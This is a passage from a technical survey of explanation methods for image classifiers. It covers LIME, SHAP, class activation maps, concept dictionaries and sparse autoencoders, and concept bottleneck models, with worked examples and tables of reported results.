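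For smooth classifiers, LIME's coefficients also resemble the scores from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path between the photograph and the filled-in version, then multiplies it by the difference in pixel values. Garreau and Mardaoui took the five highest-scoring parts under each method and divided the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across both lists. They got 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for a modern version of Inception, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. On large networks, the agreement is therefore well above chance but too weak for one method to replace the other.

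### The choice of parts and fill

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, show the problem with the average-colour fill on a real network. The network gave a photograph of an Eskimo dog a probability of 83 per cent for the right class. The probability was still 77 per cent when all parts but one were painted in their average colours, but only 9 per cent when the same parts were painted black. The average colours blurred the dog without hiding it, partly because the edges between the parts often follow the edges of objects.

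They repeated the test on 100 ImageNet photographs, dividing each into 5 to 40 parts. They hid from none to all of the parts, using eight kinds of fill and 20 random patterns for each number of hidden parts, and measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. Filling with the average colour changed the probability least, and its difference from the other fills grew as the parts got smaller, since a small patch already looks much like its average. The other seven fills (black, white, red, green, blue, pink and random colours) had similar effects to one another.

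Sokol and Flach conclude that users should avoid the average colour. The evidence that it hides too little is strong, but a larger drop in probability doesn't by itself make black a good fill. Part of the drop may occur because a photograph full of black patches looks strange. As they note, using any single colour assumes that no class is biased towards it, and a network could associate white patches with snow. The single colours also gave similar results on average, but they may still produce different explanations for a given photograph.

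The parts may not correspond to anything a person would name, because the software divides images by colour and position. Sokol and Flach say that dividing the image into meaningful parts, or asking the user to divide it, usually works better.

Text avoids the fill problem, since a classifier can usually process a sentence with a word missing. The problem is worse for tables of numbers. LIME divides each numerical column into bins, and a feature is on when its value falls into the same bin as in the explained case. It is off for any other bin, so values below and above the original bin are treated the same. Many different rows therefore share one on/off list, and the features are no longer sufficient.

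A hypothetical classifier uses only wing length, and its average output is 0.9 for birds in the explained bin, 0.1 for shorter wings and 0.7 for longer ones. If LIME samples shorter and longer wings equally often, the average for "off" is 0.4 and the coefficient is 0.5. If three quarters of the off samples have longer wings, the average is 0.55 and the coefficient drops to 0.35, even though the classifier and the bird are the same.

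Sokol and Flach derive this dependence for two features and note that someone could manipulate an explanation by choosing where to sample. They recommend drawing the bins with a decision tree, which puts the boundaries where the predictions change. On four standard datasets, trees produced more uniform bins than quartiles while using far fewer of them, especially in the neighbourhood of a single case. However, Sokol and Flach measured uniformity by the true labels rather than a classifier's predictions, so the experiment doesn't directly show a gain in fidelity.

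### Fixing the weights by axioms

LIME's closeness formula does not follow from the problem. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP keeps the linear model over on/off lists but derives its weights from three requirements. First, the contributions and the constant must add up to the classifier's output for the original input. Second, a part that is absent from the original gets no credit. Third, if the classifier changes so that a part's effect grows or stays the same whichever other parts are on, that part's coefficient must not fall.

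Only one set of coefficients meets all three, the Shapley values from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average effect of switching it on, taken over every order in which the parts could be switched on. In the redpoll example, the constant is 0.1 and the values are about 0.48 for the crown, 0.23 for the breast and 0.08 for the snow. Together with the constant, they add up to 0.9, apart from rounding. Lundberg and Lee show that a regression like LIME's also produces these values if it uses a particular weighting formula. The axioms determine the coefficients only after someone has chosen the parts and the meaning of "off". Shapley values also tend to give every part some credit, so the explanation can be long.

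### A sparsity budget with a guarantee

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) combine SHAP's first requirement with a strict limit on length. Their features are +1 or −1, and an explanation is a list of weights w that meets two conditions:

- At most k weights are non-zero, counting the constant.
- The explanation is anchored, meaning that w·x = f(x) for the explained input x.

In one example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8 per cent. The explanation has two terms. A low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points, and a short credit history adds 11.

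The fidelity error of an explanation is the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over altered inputs z. Its relevance error is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over only those altered inputs that the linear model scores the same as x, so that w·z = w·x. For a classifier that outputs +1 or −1, the relevance error is the probability that such an input is classified differently from x. A borrower who reads the explanation as a reason for the decision presumably expects the relevance error to be small.

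Minimising the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error and prove that it limits the other:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The number σ sets how close the altered inputs stay to x. Each feature flips independently with a probability of 1/(1 + e^σ), which is about 0.27 for σ = 1. The proof starts with the group of inputs where w·z = w·x. Anchoring means that w·z also equals f(x) on this group, so the two errors measure the same thing there. The fidelity error over all inputs is at least the error on this group times the group's probability. The group includes every input on which none of the k features flips, so its probability is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

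For k = 5, the factor is 32 when σ = 0, 4.8 when σ = 1 and 1.9 when σ = 2. The guarantee does not hold in reverse, since an explanation with a low relevance error can still have a high fidelity error.

Koriche and colleagues tested this on 16 tabular datasets, using one neural network per dataset and explaining ten inputs per network. They set k = 5 and σ = 1 and used 5,000 altered inputs. The table compares LIME with their exact solver on four of the datasets, and lower numbers are better.

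| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Californian house prices | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

LIME often has the lower fidelity error because its explanations don't have to be anchored, meaning they don't have to match the classifier's output for the explained input. They missed that output in all 160 cases, by an average of 0.78 on Nomao, where the outputs are −1 and 1. LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME's relevance error with 100,000 altered inputs was still higher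 than that of anchored explanations with 100.

The comparison of methods is convincing because the results are consistent across datasets, although they varied so much between inputs that the gap on any one dataset is uncertain. The exact solver reached its two-minute limit on nearly all inputs from the larger datasets. An approximate method took about a tenth of a second and produced almost the same errors.

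But the earlier problem of what "off" means remains. The experiments turn each numerical column into four yes-or-no features, one per bin, and flip each one independently. An altered house can therefore fall into two income bins at once, or into none. With eight such columns and σ = 1, fewer than one in a thousand altered houses has exactly one bin for each column. Both house-price errors therefore mostly reflect the network's behavior on houses that can't exist.

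## Splitting an existing network at a hidden layer

LIME and SHAP use only a classifier's outputs. Anyone with access to the network can instead split it at a hidden layer and use the output of the first part as the features. If the second part is linear, the class score is exactly the sum of the features' contributions, but splitting at most layers leaves a second part that is nonlinear.

### Class activation maps

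The convolutional layers of an image network preserve the layout of the photograph. They output a stack of small grids, often 7 × 7 cells, one for each unit. The number in each cell is how strongly the unit responded in that part of the photograph. Many networks, including ResNet-50, then average each grid to a single number and apply a linear head to the averages. Averaging is also linear, so everything after the grids is linear.

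Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to trace a class score back to regions of the image. Let aₖ(i) be the value of unit k in cell i, wₖ the weight of unit k for the class, and N the number of cells. Leaving out the constant, the logit is

Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢ aₖ(i) = (1/N) Σᵢ M(i), where M(i) = Σₖ wₖ aₖ(i)

Only the order of addition has changed. The values M(i) form the class activation map (CAM). In this invented example, a network has four cells and two units, and the weights for "redpoll" are 2 and −1:

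| Cell | Unit A | Unit B | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logit is 1 whether we average the units first (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) or average the map. Each class has its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

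Zhou and colleagues display the map by stretching the grid to the size of the photograph and laying it on top as a heatmap. This assumes that each cell describes the region of the image beneath it, which doesn't follow from the algebra. In a deep network, a cell can respond to pixels far outside that region. *FAME* (2026) visualised which pixels affect each cell of a 7 × 7 grid in ResNet-101 and found regions of varying size, some large. In a shallower face recognition network, each cell stayed tied to a fairly fixed local area. So the 8 in the top left cell might come partly from snow on the right of the picture, and this is more likely in deeper networks.

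The assumption can't be completely wrong, because the maps are good at finding objects. Zhou and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, with a network trained without boxes. With five guesses at the class and box, its error rate was 37.1 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for AlexNet, an older network trained on boxes, and 26.7 per cent for GoogLeNet, trained the same way as AlexNet. But finding a bird in a photograph is easier than finding the part of the bird that led the network to choose a species.

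Networks without average pooling need to be rebuilt first. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of three networks and retrained them. Error on ImageNet rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGGnet and from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent for GoogLeNet. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9 per cent.

### Making location part of the classifier

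Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, object to the way CAM turns map values into a heatmap, because two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can have different heatmaps. The usual method sets negative values to 0 and divides the rest by the largest, which turns the redpoll map into 1, 0, 0 and 0. Adding 3 to every cell of every class's map raises all logits by 3, so the probabilities stay the same, but the redpoll heatmap becomes 1, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.

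Subtracting the smallest value before dividing solves this problem. However, the cell with the smallest value then always gets a 0, as if it had no effect. In the example, this is the bottom right cell, which counts most against a redpoll. The rescaled values also no longer add up to the classifier's output.

Much of this trouble comes from the rescaling. If we subtract the raw sparrow map from the raw redpoll map, any constant added to both cancels out, and the average of the result is exactly the difference between the two logits.

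Kim and colleagues instead change the classifier. In their design, class activation latent mapping (CALM), one branch of the network gives the probability that the decisive cue is in cell z, and another gives the probability of each class y judging by that cell. The classifier's output is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over all cells z

Each term in the sum is one cell's value in the heatmap. Suppose the cue is in the crown cell with a probability of 0.8 and in one other cell with a probability of 0.2, and that the probability of "redpoll" is 0.9 given the crown cell and 0.1 given the other. The cells contribute 0.72 and 0.02, for a total of 0.74. These contributions add up in probabilities, rather than in logits as with a linear head.

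Training uses no labels for the cue's location. One version of CALM maximises the probability of the correct label. The other uses expectation-maximisation (EM), in which the network's current estimate of the cue's location serves as a training target. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the baseline.

| Classifier | CUB (birds) | OpenImages (everyday objects) | ImageNet |
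|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| CALM, trained with EM | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CALM, trained on labels directly | 59.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the simpler last step, which leaves more work for the earlier layers. They also tested the maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts. The difference between the two species' maps should fall on those parts. The EM version of CALM had an average precision of 34.3 per cent, compared with 29.6 for CAM and 27.3 for the other version of CALM. Heatmaps from both versions of CALM have the same probabilistic meaning, so that meaning alone doesn't make a map more accurate.

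CALM also keeps the assumption that each grid cell represents the region of the photograph it covers. Its z is a cell in the grid, and Kim and colleagues stretch the grid over the photograph, as in CAM. A cell's value is a well-defined probability, but it can still depend on pixels outside that region.

### When the second part is not linear

Grad-CAM extends class activation maps (CAM) to networks with a non-linear second part. It replaces the weight wₖ with the gradient of the class score with respect to unit k, averaged over the cells. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to 0. If the second part is average pooling and a linear head, the gradient in every cell is wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as CAM.

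TCAV applies the same idea to concepts. To study "striped", a researcher collects photographs with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to tell their hidden vectors apart. The classifier's weights give a direction in the hidden layer, called a concept activation vector. The derivative of a class score along this direction measures how the score would change if the hidden vector moved slightly towards "striped". TCAV reports the share of a class's photographs for which this derivative is positive. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) instead averages the derivatives and uses the average as the concept's weight.

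Both methods fail when a small change has a different effect from a large one. Suppose c is the strength of "red crown" in the hidden layer and the second part computes

3 × min(c, 1)

so that the score stops rising once c reaches 1. At c = 0.5, the derivative is 3, which is correct for removing the crown. At c = 3, the derivative is 0, yet removing the crown would lower the score from 3 to 0. Grad-CAM would produce a blank heatmap for this photograph, although the crown is all that the classifier uses. Averaging doesn't help either. If half the photographs have c = 0.5 and half have c = 3, the average derivative is 1.5. As a weight, this would mean that removing the crown lowers the score by 0.75 in the first group and by 4.5 in the second, but the real drops are 1.5 and 3.

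Zhang and colleagues point out that the derivative is the same everywhere only if the second part of the network is linear. They therefore recommend splitting the network just before the average pooling and the linear head.

### Rewriting the hidden vector

Cutting at that point makes the second part exact, but the features are still unnamed units. One solution is to keep the cut and describe the hidden vector in terms of more readable directions. Let v be the hidden vector after pooling, and write

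v = Dz + d + ε

Each column of D is a direction, such as one for "red crown", and D is often called a dictionary. The list z contains the strength of each direction in this photograph, d is a fixed offset, and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Putting this into the linear head gives

Wv + b = (WD)z + (Wd + b) + Wε

The strengths z are now the features, WD contains their weights, and Wd + b contains the constants. The weights need no fitting, because each one is the dot product of a class's row of W with a direction. The remainder, Wε, is the part of each logit that the features don't account for. As with any feature map, other dictionaries can give the same logits.

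The size of ε alone doesn't show whether the remainder matters. In this invented example, the hidden vector is (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0). The dictionary has a direction for the first entry, "red crown", and one for the second, "long beak", but none for the other two. The redpoll row of W is (2, −1, −3, 1), the sparrow row is (1, −1, 3, 1), and all constants are 0.

| Class | Red crown | Long beak | Explained part | Remainder | Logit |
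|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redpoll | 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Sparrow | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The explanation predicts "redpoll" and the network predicts "sparrow", even though the dictionary reproduces 96 per cent of the hidden vector's squared length and ε is only 0.2 in its third entry. If ε were instead 0 in its third entry and 0.9 in its fourth, the error would be more than four times as large, but it would add 0.9 to both logits, so the probabilities wouldn't change.

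The remainder changes the predicted class when it favours another class by more than the explained part favours the class it predicts. Here, the explained part puts redpoll 1 point ahead, but the remainder favours sparrow by 1.2, so the prediction changes. To rule out a change, ε must be shorter than the lead divided by the length of the difference between the two rows, which is 1/6.08, or about 0.16.

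### Finding directions by matrix factorisation

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, finds D with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It represents each cell of each photograph as a list of numbers, one per unit. NMF then approximates all these lists as closely as possible as sums of a few shared directions, each multiplied by a strength, with no negative numbers in the directions or strengths. This suits most image networks, whose units can't have negative values. A direction's strengths across the cells of a photograph form its heatmap, and the average strengths of all the directions form z for that photograph.

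They compared NMF with two other ways of finding directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative numbers, and clustering assigns each cell to a single group. They built a separate dictionary of 5 to 50 directions for every class in ImageNet and CUB. PCA reproduced the networks' outputs best, and clustering did worst. NMF came close to PCA but fell behind as the number of directions grew.

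The methods ranked differently when tested with people. In a study with 157 participants, each question showed a photograph with one concept highlighted, and participants chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 20%.

| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
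| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF clearly beats PCA, but its lead over clustering is statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, those who saw PCA directions were right half as often as those who saw NMF directions, yet both groups were about 78 per cent confident. The task tests only whether people can recognise a concept, not whether they can predict its effect on the classifier.

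Zhang and colleagues point out that a user who needs exact explanations can drop the remainder and use the approximate model as the classifier. The explanation then matches the new classifier perfectly, but accuracy falls by 2 to 5 per cent with 30 or more directions from NMF or PCA.

### Sparse autoencoders

NMF as Zhang and colleagues use it describes each class with a short dictionary of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns one very large dictionary for all inputs but uses only a few of its directions at a time. It consists of an encoder E, which computes the strengths, and the dictionary D, which rebuilds the hidden vector from them:

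z = σ(E(v − d)), v̂ = Dz + d

The function σ makes the result sparse, for example by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to 0. Training adjusts E, D and d to minimise

‖v − v̂‖² + λ × Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the squared length of ε, and the second penalises large strengths, which pushes many of them to 0. Neither term refers to the classes or to any concept a person could name.

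Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a 65,536-feature SAE they had trained on a late layer of CLIP's image encoder. They measured readability with a tool that matches each feature to the closest of 1,197 concepts and scores the match. To measure a feature's effect, they set it to a fixed value on a blank white image and passed the result to LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. They then checked how close LLaVA's one-word description was to the feature's matched concept. The table shows the share of features above and below the average on each measure.

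| | Weak effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| Hard to read | 36.3% | 25.0% |

About half of the readable features therefore had little effect on the output. The exact shares depend on using the average as the cut-off, and a feature that matters only in combination with others may seem weak on a blank image.

The outcome was also a word from a language model, not a class score, so the percentages may not carry over to classifiers. But in any dictionary, a feature can have a clear meaning and still not affect the prediction, as happens when its weights in WD are equal for all classes. With a linear second part, we can see this from the weights. Kulkarni and colleagues had to intervene because many non-linear layers separated their features from the output.

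The SAE also lacked many concepts. It had features for 96 per cent of the 1,197 concepts, but for only 73 per cent of 4,729 concepts related to ImageNet, the dataset they had trained it on. They propose deleting the least useful features and adding new ones for concepts the user chooses. On average, this raised their readability score by 32.1 per cent and their steering score by 14.5 per cent.

### A dictionary of phrases for CLIP

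CLIP can classify photographs without any training for the task. It encodes the photograph as a vector v and each class name as a vector t, then picks the class with the largest dot product t·v. This is already a linear head, with the class names' vectors as the rows of W.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, rewrite this score using a dictionary A with one column per phrase, such as "has feathers". The new score is a sum over phrases:

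Σⱼ (v·Aⱼ) × (t·Aⱼ)

The first factor is the feature's value for the photograph, and the second is its weight for the class. Adding a class requires no further training, because its weights come from its name. In the notation above, D = A and z = Aᵀv, so the error is ε = v − AAᵀv.

According to the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, using CLIP's own vectors for the phrases as the columns of A gives an accuracy of about 1 per cent on a hundred ImageNet classes, roughly what guessing would give. The vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69, so AAᵀv is far from v. Ozdemir and colleagues therefore start from these vectors and train A to keep its columns close to them and the class probabilities close to CLIP's.

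The table compares the result with CLIP. Accuracy is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on training classes and held-out classes. Agreement, a measure of fidelity, is how often the two give the same answer.

| Photographs | CLIP's accuracy | Accuracy with phrases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 40.8% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3% | 68.2% | 92.9% |
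| CUB (birds) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 72.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 79.9% |

On CUB, the accuracies of the new classifier and CLIP differ by less than one percentage point, but the two give different labels to 16 per cent of the photographs. Ozdemir and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction, which is true for the new classifier, because its score is exactly the sum of its phrases' contributions, but not for CLIP.

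Without the objective that keeps the columns close to the phrases, accuracy on the hundred ImageNet classes returns to CLIP's 69.3 per cent. This follows from the earlier argument about dense heads, because the dictionary has more phrases (4,751) than CLIP's vectors here have entries (1,024). But the columns then drift away from their phrases. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave much more weight to matching CLIP, unrelated phrases appeared among the strongest contributions. Even with their preferred setting, the trained columns have an average cosine similarity of only 0.65 with their phrases' original vectors. The top phrases for the cardinal, a red bird, include "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

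An explanation lists the ten phrases with the largest contributions, although an average photograph has about 490 phrases with a contribution above 0.01. Removing the top ten changed the predicted class for 16.9 per cent of photographs, while removing ten random phrases changed it for 1.4 per cent. The listed phrases therefore matter much more than most others, but the remaining phrases are enough to produce the same prediction for about five in six photographs.

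### Testing a dictionary with a simple surrogate

Each method of finding directions has tended to come with its own test of fidelity. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that many of these tests give misleading results. An explanation consists of directions and an importance for each direction, and testing it requires a surrogate that turns these into class scores. They set three requirements:

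- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a reader has to do in their head. If it takes a neural network to get from the concepts to the prediction, the reader still doesn't know how the classifier reached it.
- It should use every part of the explanation. Otherwise, the importances could be wrong without affecting the result.
- The test should count errors on all classes, not just the predicted one.

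Their own surrogate, SURF, needs no training. It multiplies each concept's strength by its importance for the class and adds up the products. One of their two measures of error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the surrogate to match the classifier.

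To check the tests, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance, for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 object classes. The perfect explanation has one direction per class, taken from the network's linear head. They then randomised the importances, and finally the directions as well. With a good test, the measured error should grow at each step. They compared SURF with two other tests. Zhang and colleagues' test rebuilds the hidden vector and runs the original head on it. Yeh and colleagues' completeness test rebuilds the hidden vector with a trained neural network.

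| Explanation | SURF | Rebuilt vector | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Everything random | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't detect that the importances are random because it never uses them. With the trained network, the entirely random explanation gets the best result. The experiment also shows why matching the top class isn't enough. With random importances, the SURF surrogate still picked the same class as the network for 97.5 per cent of photographs, although most of its probability was misplaced.

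Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven existing methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Misplaced probability | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One sparse dictionary for all classes | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | NMF | 0.628 | 98.9% |
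| CRAFT | Repeated NMF | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | Maximises completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. That conclusion is strict for the first few methods, which almost always pick the right class and may be good enough for a reader who only wants to know why the classifier chose it. They are less suitable for explaining why the classifier ranked redpoll above sparrow, since that depends on both scores. The SAE's results also vary between networks. On VGG11, another image network, it misplaced 0.567 of the probability and matched the top class only 62.4 per cent of the time.

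Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes for the errors. First, most of the methods find a class's directions using only photographs of that class, so the directions describe other photographs badly. Second, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD reproduce the logits exactly only if they include a remainder, which explanations leave out because nobody can interpret it. As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse.

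Another common test deletes the most important concepts and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja reject it because setting a concept to 0 may not remove it cleanly, and the altered input or hidden vector may be unlike anything the network normally processes. The second problem is most serious when the layers after the deletion are non-linear. If they are linear, deleting a concept only subtracts its contribution, as in the test on CLIP.

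SURF measures only fidelity. The explanation that scores perfectly uses the network's own logits, apart from the constants, as its features, which is the trivial split that explains nothing. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend combining SURF with a study of how well people understand the concepts. The test also works only at the final linear layer, because at earlier layers, adding up the parts of even a perfect description of the hidden vector wouldn't give the class scores.

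## Classifiers trained to predict through named features

Splitting a trained network's class scores into contributions from named features often leaves part of each score unexplained, because training did not tie the hidden layer to words that people use. Concept bottleneck models are instead trained to predict named features first, then the label from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and compared several ways of training such classifiers.

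With a linear head, the explanation matches the classifier's output exactly. It is much less certain that the features represent the concepts they are named after, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### Two losses and three ways to train

A concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)), where g turns a photograph x into a list of predicted feature values, ĉ = g(x), and f turns that list into a label. In the notation used so far, g is φ and f is usually a linear head. The training data must include each photograph's label y and true feature values c, such as a 1 for "red crown" if an annotator saw one.

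Training uses two losses. The feature loss Lc penalises differences between ĉ and c, and the label loss Ly penalises a low probability for the right label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the true feature values and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true feature values. At test time, f receives g's predictions instead.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to predict the label from g's predictions.
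- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λLc(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the feature loss counts.

In the formal definitions of *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), independent and sequential training produce the same g and differ only in f. Suppose this g often mistakes short beaks for long ones. Independent training still gives the beak its full weight, because f is fitted only to true beak lengths, while sequential training gives it less weight because f is fitted to g's unreliable predictions. Joint training can also change g, so that its "long beak" output starts to respond to anything that helps predict the species, provided the feature loss doesn't rise too much.

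*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a further mismatch in independent training. The head learns from true values but receives probabilities at test time, so it may have to handle a value of 0.7 for "red crown" after seeing only ones and zeros.

On the CUB bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured errors of 24.0 per cent with independent training, 24.3 with sequential training and 19.9 with joint training. On knee X-rays, where the model predicts a grade for the severity of arthritis, the errors were nearly equal (0.435, 0.418 and 0.418). Koh and colleagues describe all three methods as comparable to ordinary networks. Joint training, which lets the label influence the features, lowered the error on the birds by about four percentage points, and much of the later debate is about where such gains come from.

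### Correcting a feature by hand

Named features let a person correct the classifier without retraining it. Take the redpoll classifier from the first section, which has a constant of −0.5. In a new photograph, the bird's head is in shadow, and g fails to detect the red crown.

| Feature | Weight | Predicted value | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Long beak | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
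| Webbed feet | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Probability of "redpoll" | | 0.38 | 0.79 |

A birdwatcher who can make out the crown sets its value to 1, and the answer changes to "redpoll". Researchers usually simulate this on a test set by replacing more and more predicted feature values with the true ones and tracking the error. Espinosa Zarlenga describes this as a test of whether the classifier uses its features as an expert would. He adds that interventions can supply hints in advance, such as when a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

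In many models the head receives each feature as a logit instead of a probability. A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, which a user can't enter. Instead, users usually enter the 95th percentile of that feature's logits for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". This assumes that a very high logit means "present" and nothing else.

### Features without hand labels

CUB has 11,788 photographs with 312 attributes each, so its annotators had to give about 3.7 million answers. Few other collections have labels like these. Tapli and colleagues describe later methods that need less labelling. Some learn a direction for each feature from a small set of example photographs, as TCAV does. Others give a language model the class names, ask it to list descriptive features, and use a model such as CLIP to score each feature on each photograph.

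A language model that sees only class names can suggest features that the photographs don't show. For a collection of skin lesions, De Santis, Tong and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Their own method starts from what a trained network has already learned:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's hidden layer, and drop the directions that are almost never active.
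2. Show GPT-4.1, a model that handles both images and text, ten photographs on which a direction is strongly active and ten on which it is inactive. Ask for a short name that isn't the name of a class.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named feature is present in up to about 1,000 photographs, half of them chosen because the direction is active.
4. Train a new feature layer on these marks, freeze it, and fit a sparse linear head to its outputs.

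The third step is necessary because a name is only a hypothesis about what a direction responds to. The final model therefore doesn't use the original directions as its features. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per feature, or roughly 420 dollars for the 2,648 features used on ImageNet.

The table shows accuracy in per cent at an NCC of 5, which means about five features contribute to each class score. The VLG-CBM results are for the version that labels every feature on photographs of all classes.

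| Classifier | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Features found inside the network | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM (word list, object detector) | 69.1 | 64.6 | Too costly |
| LF-CBM (word list, CLIP) | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |

Features found inside the network therefore recover most of its accuracy. The comparison doesn't measure fidelity to the original network.

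The new features were also easier to predict. De Santis, Tong and colleagues measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a feature's score is higher for a random photograph with the feature than for a random one without it. On CUB, the average AUC was 90 per cent for their features and 62 per cent for VLG-CBM's, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But each method's labels came from another model, so a high AUC only shows that the labels are consistent enough to learn.

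In one example, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that feature to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A doctor could make this correction only if the feature's value depended on such nests.

### How a named feature leaks

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of redpolls and house finches, and annotators mark every bird as having a red crown. The true feature value is then always 1, so it can't distinguish the two species. A network could still score the crown at 0.9 for every redpoll and 0.8 for every house finch. A reader would take both scores to mean "present", and both exceed a threshold of 0.5. The same was true of the scores for the earlier snow-sensitive feature.

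A linear head can separate the two species with a weight of 40 on the red-crown feature and a constant of −34. The redpoll logit is then 40 × 0.9 − 34 = 2 for redpolls and 40 × 0.8 − 34 = −2 for house finches, which gives redpoll probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The explanation would attribute these predictions to the red crown, even though all the birds have one.

Joint training rewards this. With λ = 1 and cross-entropy for both losses, we can compare two solutions:

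| Crown scores | Feature loss | Label loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both species | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 for redpolls, 0.8 for house finches | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The lower score for house finches slightly increases the feature loss but removes most of the label loss. A larger λ doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the network can move the two scores closer together, to 0.9 and 0.89, and the head can compensate with a weight of 400. Scores this close add almost nothing to the feature loss. A penalty on large weights would make this harder.

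Independent training largely prevents this form of leakage, because the head is never trained on values such as 0.9 or 0.8. Researchers therefore often use independently trained models as a low-leakage baseline.

Espinosa Zarlenga gives the definition in terms of mutual information. A feature leaks information about the label if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

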